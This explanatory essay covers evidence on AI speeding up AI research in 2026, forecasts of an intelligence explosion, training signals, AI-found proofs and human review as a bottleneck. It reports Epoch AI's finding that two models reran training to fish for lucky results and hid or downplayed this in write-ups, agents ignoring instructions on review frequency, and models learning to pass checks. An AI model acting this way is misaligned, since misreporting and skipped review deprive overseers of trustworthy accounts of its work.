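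The amount of code staff produce is a cruder check. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The increase began in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and sped up in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is a large one, given how easily AI produces long code.

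### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

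Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

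METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It also said those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

Half a year earlier, in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4.6 and anything less capable. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It thought Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which is roughly what METR had found by November.

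### Where AI still falls short as a researcher

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI does noticeably worse on tasks without them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 20, 2026) presents METR's latest round of tests, which used more open-ended and much longer tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

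The exponential trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

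*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a whole piece of AI research alone. Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and told them to invent a new method for the later stages of training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

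On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their written reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

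Newer models did better, but they probably already knew about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Even models that knew the method could not fully reproduce its gains, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. However, this is only one task, with one paper as the standard, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

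*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) evaluated agents by human judgement instead of a score. In a "shadow evaluation", an AI agent works on the central question of a good unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and did not fundamentally change their approach after that. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed.

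These findings are consistent with METR's estimate, because an agent that can't complete a project alone can still make the people who use it several times faster. At Anthropic, people still choose questions and notice when an approach has failed, while AI does a growing share of the work in between. But in Tadepalli's model, the tasks that AI can't do limit the total speedup, and the tests suggest that those tasks include choosing a direction, abandoning a bad one and reporting honestly on the result.

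The public record of research is also mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) traces the history of improvements on seven optimisation problems, including file compression, training a small language model quickly and the chess program Stockfish. None showed a clear change in the rate of improvement, even though AI had contributed to two of the records. Over the same period, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and new mathematics visibly sped up. The seven series may be a poor guide to research inside companies with stronger models and far more computing power, but they are a reason to doubt that AI was speeding up every kind of technical research by the summer of 2026.

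### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects progress to be very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. By this estimate, the loop needs growing spending on chips and staff to keep going.

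According to Naam, as summarized in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Naam expects each increase in capability to speed up research by less than the last, and argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

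That last point looks weaker now, because METR's assessment came out less than six weeks after Naam published in September. Even Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists who also doubt that an explosion is likely, accept that progress has accelerated. But they argue that each unit of progress takes more resources than the one before, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

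The claim about resources has held up better. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures on its own staff as showing that a researcher near the top of the range used about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, such spending can't double many more times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but by then the company had more computing power as well as better coding agents.

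METR's finding doesn't refute Naam's main claim either. A loop too weak to sustain itself could still double the pace for a while before slowing down, whereas a self-sustaining one would keep raising the pace. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, which hints at such a rise. But the guess relies on a few models with wide error bars, and another year of scores would be much more informative.

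Smith quotes a different reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where within a few years AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In both fields, much progress comes from great persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, and a program can check many of the answers. AI's progress in AI research could therefore look modest until shortly before it overtakes the best human researchers.

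The comparison is good for some parts of AI research but doubtful for others. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but a full-scale test of a training method is slow and expensive. METR's judgement tasks and the shadow evaluations had no automatic score. Naam and Patel therefore disagree partly about how much of AI research developers can turn into problems with a verifiable reward.

### What forecasters expect

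METR's result surprised many close observers. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Several forecasters now expect an intelligence explosion sooner than they did.

Cotra gives the shortest timescale, extrapolating that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. According to jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will begin in 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research could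 plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

Patel expects somewhat slower progress. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, largely because of what had happened in mathematics, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In a debate that Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, more than a decade after Anthropic's research would be nearly automated on Todd's trend line. Erdil still gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

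## What AI systems can learn without being understood

These forecasts depend partly on how much AI can learn without waiting for people. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to make outputs with good scores more likely. It requires a score for each output but no explanation of why the output is good, so whether learning requires human judgment depends on where the scores come from. Developers get them from five main sources.

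| Training signal | What judges an output | Time per judgement | What people must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | A program compares the model's guess with the next word a person wrote | Far less than a second | Nothing new, though the writers knew their subject |
| Human ratings | A person picks the better of two answers | Minutes for a short answer, days for a long project | Enough to recognise a good answer |
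| AI ratings | Another model applies written criteria | Seconds | The criteria |
| Verifiable rewards | A program runs a test or checks a proof | Less than a second to several hours | What the check measures |
| Self-play | The rules of a game determine the winner | The length of one game | The rules |

Human text gives a model most of its general knowledge, but people have to write it first. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that it is also the wrong kind of data for most jobs, because the internet is full of descriptions and advice but holds few step-by-step records of people doing the work. Code is the main exception, because the text itself is the work. Reed gives the example of Claude, which writes compelling strategy advice for the board game Dominion but is not a great player.

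People rate answers slowly. If fifty raters take two minutes over each comparison, they produce 12,000 judgements in an eight-hour day, far fewer than the millions of answers a model can write in that time. Developers therefore train a second model to predict what the raters would prefer, and use it to score new answers. The raters need to know only that an answer is good, not why. But recognising a good answer gets harder as the work becomes longer and more expert, and raters can prefer a wrong answer that looks right.

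AI ratings remove even that delay, because somebody writes the criteria, a model applies them, and no person has to read the outputs. But if the model being trained finds a kind of answer that gets high ratings it doesn't deserve, training will reinforce it until somebody notices.

A verifiable reward is harder to exploit, and it can also help produce new training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI can generate many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers prove correct, and give them to future models as training examples. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it.

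People still have to choose a check that measures the right thing. In SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, models fix real bugs in open-source software. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass the automatic grading. A model trained on such a check learns quickly, but part of what it learns is how to pass the check.

### AlphaGo Zero

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the task keeps getting harder without anyone designing new problems. The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from records of expert games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played against itself, at first more or less at random.

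Before each move, the program's neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. The program then used those estimates to search ahead, which gave a better choice of move than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the network to match the results of the search and to predict who had actually won. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. After three days of this training, the program played at a superhuman level.

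Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. It used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, yet it played better than the versions that used it. Hanson had argued in the debate that this kind of accumulated knowledge, spread across many firms, would stop any one project from racing ahead. Yudkowsky also stressed that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any professional, without redesigning themselves. He admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against gains that fast.

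Hanson replied that the question had always been whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. Software has long included simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, so finding one more is little evidence about whether a few simple ones will ever be enough. He thought that human-level AI might still be centuries away.

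The forecast of centuries now looks badly wrong. Otherwise, later events have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models handle a very wide range of tasks with one basic architecture, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. But they gained this ability by learning from an enormous stock of human writing, which is the sort of accumulated knowledge that Hanson thought essential.

AlphaGo Zero far surpassed people at Go, and AlphaZero did the same at chess, without anyone explaining good moves to them. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system, which lets a program learn by playing itself, but added that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it.

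### Proofs that came before understanding

Mathematical proofs can be checked about as strictly as games of Go. Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and if it accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if no one has followed the argument.

AI can now search for proofs on a scale that nobody could follow in full. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, in 88 hours, and announced the solution in September 2026. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) puts this at about 4,000 years of full-time thinking by one person. Nobody has to read all of that, because only the finished proof needs checking.

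On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote the next day, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), that if the proofs held up, his field had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem, and it came with a Lean proof.

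Aaronson (2026) reported the same day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of these results yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper on it so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for the main properties of one part of the construction, it had to piece them together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

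The order of events is clearest for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so the number of steps must grow exponentially with *n*.

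Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI was first to announce a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, on October 26, with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its paper the next day, after its researchers had worked with Claude on the presentation. The page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

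Simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali were available by October 28. That day, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to assume the hypothesis had been refuted, although he had not verified the proof himself. OpenAI had arranged for three leading theorists, including two who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study its proof.

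*An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof by November 28. This was about six weeks after Claude found its algorithm. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions.

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, so people still had to make sure that the statement meant what it should. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found the formal statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper doesn't give this figure. Anyone hoping to use the algorithm would want to know it, but whether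 the theorem is true doesn't depend on it.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture followed a similar course. It concerns polynomials in *n* yes-or-no inputs whose value always stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one input has a substantial influence on its value, where "substantial" depends on the polynomial's degree and not on *n*. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown that this would rule out one kind of quantum speedup. On most inputs, a quantum computer could not answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

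In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes running its research system on the conjecture with a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. PSI then ran the system on related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. Nothing in the account suggests that the run paused for a person to understand the first proof.

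PSI announced the result on November 6. Two days later, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had gone through it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition. An earlier proof attempt, which he had blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

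Mathematicians relied on proofs they didn't understand long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985, he checked every step of a difficult proof but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. He also gave up on fully understanding some famous results and trusted their authors and other readers instead. Those authors presumably understood their own work, whereas in October 2026 a result could be settled before anyone understood it.

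The result of Lean's check can also serve as a reward for learning, so a developer could train a model on a newly checked proof before anyone had read it. PSI's proof still depends on human work, since it builds on ideas that mathematicians had published earlier. Even with a perfect check, a system may fail to solve a problem. By Fortnow's account, OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received.

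Formal checking can be awkward too. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a computation that anyone in the field can see is fast, but that is very complicated to prove fast in Lean. Fortnow uses the example to explain why one of OpenAI's October results, on whether randomness helps computers with very little memory, had no Lean proof. OpenAI released one after he drafted the post.

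### Where automatic checks run out

Reed accepts that AI companies may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field, because models get good at what they practise and most tasks offer nothing suitable to practise on. No program can tell, for instance, whether a negotiating strategy was wise or whether customers will want a product. Making a model learn more from each example doesn't help with tasks that have no examples.

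Reed argues that simulated practice has two problems. First, a model that doesn't yet understand a task can't determine whether success in the simulation means success in reality. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. A company, for example, finds out what customers prefer when they buy or refuse, so even a very sophisticated simulator would have nothing to copy.

Building practice tasks also takes scarce human labour. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, where one engineer may spend a week building one that fixes a single weakness in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, who runs a similar company, told Transformer that training a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input requires experts in such attacks, and the supply of such experts is limited. He said going too fast would "just produce slop".

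Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, is more optimistic. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so it must be possible to learn far more efficiently. Automated researchers might discover how. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to overcome the remaining shortages.

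The comparison understates how much experience the teenager needs, because it leaves out some sixteen years of learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Even so, it weakens Reed's case a little. The 20 hours have to be on real roads, but a fleet of cars could collect that much driving in minutes. The important unknown is how much real experience an efficient learner would need.

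Reed estimates that these difficulties would lengthen a takeoff by several years. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings before they could start training, that the first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. His estimate is a guess, but the stages he describes are hard to do in parallel.

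Self-driving cars have faced such delays. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which the cars took decades to develop because safety limited how fast each round of learning could go, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. Some feedback is even slower, and an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing.

Very little of this feedback requires anyone to understand what the AI did. A customer can return a product without knowing how it works, and a car crashes whether or not an engineer can explain why. So even if Reed is right that data is scarce, what's missing is mostly experience and judgements, not understanding.

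### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

The shortage would matter less if models could learn on tasks with automatic checks and then apply what they learned elsewhere. Davidson argues that an AI able to quickly learn law, video games and drug discovery would probably have found a general way of learning. It might then need only a small sample of human-made tasks to confirm that the method worked in a new field.

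Reed doubts that skills learned through reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, transfer broadly. When he wrote in May 2026, developers had been using the method on a large scale for well over a year, and he had seen no compelling evidence of such transfer. He also points out that AI companies keep buying environments for one skill after another, which would be a strange use of money if they expected broad transfer. But they might do this simply because it is the quickest way to improve the next product.

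Neither offers a direct measurement. METR's finding that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding fits Reed's view. OpenAI's mathematics papers offer some support too, because a system that could prove the Unique Games Conjecture described the proof very badly. Fortnow thinks that Claude writes proofs up better, though it may be worse at finding them. Lean can score a proof but not an explanation, so the bad description could mean that skill at proving carries over poorly to explaining. It could also mean that OpenAI put little effort into the writing, with more than 700 papers to release.

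There is, however, some evidence that training on checkable tasks also helps AI with other work. Mazor and Pass called ChatGPT invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches, and Moshkovitz used Astra to make sense of a nearly unreadable paper. No program can reliably score that kind of help, yet models trained heavily on checkable tasks were good at it. The same models had also learned from human text and ratings, so it isn't clear where the skill came from. Some transfer seems likely, but these examples can't show whether it would be enough to take AI beyond the best people in fields where it has had little practice.

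### What human judgement can slow

Human judgement can slow learning when success depends on what people think or choose, or when only experts can build the practice tasks. It can do little to slow learning in games, formal mathematics or programming with good tests, unless somebody decides to stop the training. AI research includes both kinds of task. A program can measure how fast a model trains or how well it scores on a benchmark, but it can't easily determine which question is worth a month of computing time. Reed told Transformer that choosing questions well takes real-world experience that no current dataset captures.

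If progress on checkable tasks is enough for AI to keep improving AI, a shortage of human judgement would limit the breadth of a takeoff more than its speed. AI could become far better than people at mathematics, programming and much of AI research while remaining mediocre at running a company or winning an election.

The need for human understanding limits the speed of AI progress less than the need for human judgement does. A rater has to recognise a good answer and an engineer has to choose a sensible test, but none of the five training signals requires anyone to explain what the model learned. If the need for understanding slows progress even when no rule requires it, the delay must come from the work around training, where people decide what to try next and whether to trust the result.

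## Human review as the slowest step in AI research

Suppose one round of AI research takes six months. For five of those months, a company designs, trains and tests a new system, and AI can speed up all of that work. In the remaining month, people study the result until they can explain it and decide whether to build on it. If AI makes the first five months of work ten times faster, that work takes half a month, but the study still takes a month. The whole round then takes 1.5 months, so it is only four times faster than before.

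Increasing the speed-up of AI's part from 10 times to 100 times adds little overall. AI's part shrinks to about a day and a half, and the whole round takes 1.05 months, 5.7 times faster than at the start. Even if AI did its part instantly, the round would still take a month, so the whole round can't become more than six times faster.

Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer brings less and less:

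overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can accelerate (five sixths in the example), and s is how many times faster AI does that work. As s grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), so its limit depends only on the share left to people. If that share were 1 percent, the limit would be a 100-fold speedup.

| Speed-up of AI's part | Length of a round | Speed-up of the round | Growth in a year if each round doubles capability |
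|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 | 4 times |
| 10 times | 1.5 months | 4 | 256 times |
| 100 times | 1.05 months | 5.7 | about 2,800 times |
| Unlimited | 1 month | 6 | 4,096 times |

Each generation takes at least the month spent on human study. Ord's result on generation times implies that any such minimum rules out a vertical asymptote, but still allows the growth in the last column. If superintelligence were ten doublings away, the loop would take five years at the original pace and ten months at one month per round. A month of human study per round would therefore rule out a takeoff lasting weeks, but not one lasting less than a year.

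People could also study one system while AI builds the next. Each round would then take as long as the longer of the two parts, so a company would reach the cap of six once AI was five times faster, but the cap wouldn't rise as long as people studied every system. Studying only every fourth system would raise it to 24, but people would then have to understand four rounds of changes at once.

Long training runs also slow each round of research, though Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. More efficient algorithms can shorten those runs, but they don't reduce the time people need for reading.

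All of this assumes the study always takes a month. If people instead need a month for each doubling of capability, a round that produces three doublings takes three months to study. Capability can then never grow faster than one doubling a month, so growth can't keep speeding up. This is a much stronger limit than a fixed month. Whether it applies depends on how the human effort needed grows with the amount of new work.

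### The novelty bottleneck

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that human effort grows in proportion to the amount of novel work, however good the AI is. Liang treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. Novelty (ν) is the share of decisions where the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. Verifiability (*v*) is how far a program can check whether the output is correct. Both range from 0 to 1.

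People do four things in this model. They tell the AI what they want, check what it produces, correct its errors and split the task into pieces it can handle. Each of these costs some effort per decision, so the total is:

human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + splitting) × *E*

Suppose a task involves 1,000 decisions, of which 10 percent are new. Each new decision takes one unit of effort to explain, and every decision takes 0.05 units to check. Leaving out correction and splitting, the person spends 150 units. An AI that halves the share of new decisions reduces this to 100, but doubling the size of the task then raises it to 200.

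Longer tasks need more correction because small errors add up. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and at 95 percent the chance is below 1 percent. For an 80 percent chance of no errors between checks, somebody has to check every 4 steps at 95 percent reliability and every 22 steps at 99 percent. A more reliable AI needs fewer checks, but at any given reliability, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many.

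Novelty and verifiability together give four cases:

| | A program can check the result | Only people can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly routine work** | Simple bug fixes: about the same effort however large the task | Standard reports: effort grows with the amount to review |
| **Mostly new work** | A new algorithm with a test suite: effort grows with the task, but slowly | Frontier research or product strategy: effort grows fastest, because people must both explain and check |

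In Liang's illustrative numbers, work that is 80 percent new takes a person 0.87 units of effort per decision without automatic checks and 0.18 with perfect ones. This is an almost fivefold reduction, but total effort still doubles when the task is twice as large.

Liang acknowledges that the conclusion depends heavily on assuming that decisions are roughly independent and that a constant share of them needs a person. Proportional growth follows from these two assumptions almost by definition, and Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". Liang's simulations also show proportional growth, but they use the same assumptions, so they aren't separate evidence.

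The remaining assumptions are easier to doubt. One is that checking requires people to inspect the output, which isn't true of work with good tests or formal proofs. Another is that a person supplies the goal, so an AI pursuing its own goals falls outside the model. Liang also assumes that the AI doesn't learn during a task. If it did, and the chance that a decision was new was inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, a thousand decisions would need about 7 explanations and a million would need about 14. Liang considers this the most likely way for the argument to fail, though no system could learn this way when the paper came out in March 2026.

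A later result in mathematics is hard to reconcile with the model. Without human input, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though the algorithm was extremely novel. Liang argues that people must still explain what they want even when checking is perfect, because being able to recognise a correct answer doesn't reveal what it is. But an AI with a perfect check can keep searching until an answer passes. Liang partly allows for this, granting that human effort stays about constant when people can fully state the goal and a program can check it.

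Some capability research fits that description. A company can ask for the same benchmark score with half the computing power and measure the result. Other goals are harder to state in advance. Liang gives the example of asking an AI to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The person may reject an app that is legally doubtful or likely to collapse after six months, but may only discover these preferences when they see the proposal. Alignment research probably has more goals of this kind, since people don't fully know in advance what behaviour they would object to.

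Liang expects new AI architectures and training methods to remain a bottleneck in recursive self-improvement, because each insight depends on the one before, so adding more agents can't speed up the sequence. On Liang's account, an AI that thought 100 times faster than a person could still get through a year of such insights in a few days. Progress would then depend on how fast the AI thinks, and people may not be following it at all. The argument supports a limit on how much parallel agents can speed up research much better than it supports a limit set by human understanding.

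Liang also applies Amdahl's law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent is a chain of insights, the speedup is capped at ten times, so a century of progress takes at least ten years. Five years would require the insights to take up at most 5 percent of the work. Nobody has measured this share, and a small difference in it greatly changes the estimate.

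Adding reviewers would help less than one might expect. In Liang's model of a team, each person has to fit their own work together with the work of everyone else's AI agents. If the agents become ten times as productive, the best team size for one large task falls from 100 people to 18, and the shortest time to finish falls only from 100 units to 55. These figures illustrate the effect but don't measure it, because Liang chose the coordination overhead behind them.

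The important question for a takeoff is how quickly the human effort per decision falls from one generation of AI to the next. Liang accepts that this effort falls as new work becomes routine. If each generation made twice as many decisions, but each decision needed half as much explanation and checking, people's total effort would stay the same. Liang expects a gradual fall over decades, based on the history of writing, calculus and programming, but unlike AI in a takeoff, none of these improved itself.

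### How much people would have to read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) compares how much AI agents could write with how much human researchers could read. It assumes 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly 10^12 tokens a day in total. A thousand human researchers, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, could read about 10^8 words a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If computing power kept doubling every seven months and the number of agents grew with it, the ratio would reach about a million in four years.

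The assumed writing speed looks high. OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes problem, or about 41 tokens a second each. At that rate they would write 35 billion tokens a day, and the ratio would be around 350. The agents would still write far more than anyone could read.

A person may be able to understand and explain a result after reading only a small part of what AI agents wrote while producing it, because much of that record is failed attempts, repeated code and messages between agents. The head of a large laboratory doesn't read every note the staff write either.

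A better measure would be how many results people have to judge and how long each one takes. Suppose the 10,000 agents produce 100 important findings a day, and a researcher needs two days to understand each one. That would keep 200 researchers busy, so a staff of 1,000 could keep up. At 1,000 findings a day, the company would need 2,000 researchers, and a staff of 1,000 would fall further behind every day. Lermen's estimate can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it counts tokens and not findings.

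The volume of text matters more when people are checking whether the agents behaved honestly. For example, someone reading the models' write-ups in Epoch AI's test could easily have missed the repeated training runs that inflated the models' scores. Lermen expects companies to rely on automatic summaries. These could keep only about one word in every 10,000, and the summarizer would decide what to keep. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few rounds go well, as they do with other automated systems.

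### The cost of checking a research result

Researchers need time to judge even a single finding. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that AI has made plausible research easy to produce but not much easier to check. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged many people from submitting bad ones. AI is already weakening that barrier. In October 2025, a major preprint site stopped accepting computer science surveys that hadn't passed peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write.

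To check a paper, a reader has to find its main claims and the evidence for them, work out any unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma separates validity, which is whether the claims hold, from novelty and significance. An expert can often make a first guess about novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure. Validity usually takes longest to judge, because the expert has to follow the whole argument, and a smooth narrative can make it hard to see how its parts depend on one another.

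An author writes a paper once, but every reader who wants to check it has to do so separately. If checking takes a day, fifty readers spend fifty days in total. An improvement in AI can let one author produce many more papers with little extra work, but each paper still needs checking.

Some of this applies less to an AI company than to public science. A company can have one team check a result on everyone's behalf, rerun the experiment and require its agents to record every step. It also doesn't get flooded with low-effort papers from outsiders. But its agents can produce results as quickly as anyone's, and their write-ups can be just as misleading.

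The consequences of a mistake also matter. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes research in which AI agents search the literature, run experiments and draft papers, while people choose the direction and remain responsible for quality. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which a programmer accepts AI-written code without reading it. Feng and Liu think researchers shouldn't accept AI output unread, because a false research claim can mislead a whole field, while a faulty prototype only wastes an afternoon. In recursive self-improvement, a mistake could also end up in the next system and in everything that system helps to build.

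### What happened in software

At software companies, AI already produces work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it goes in.

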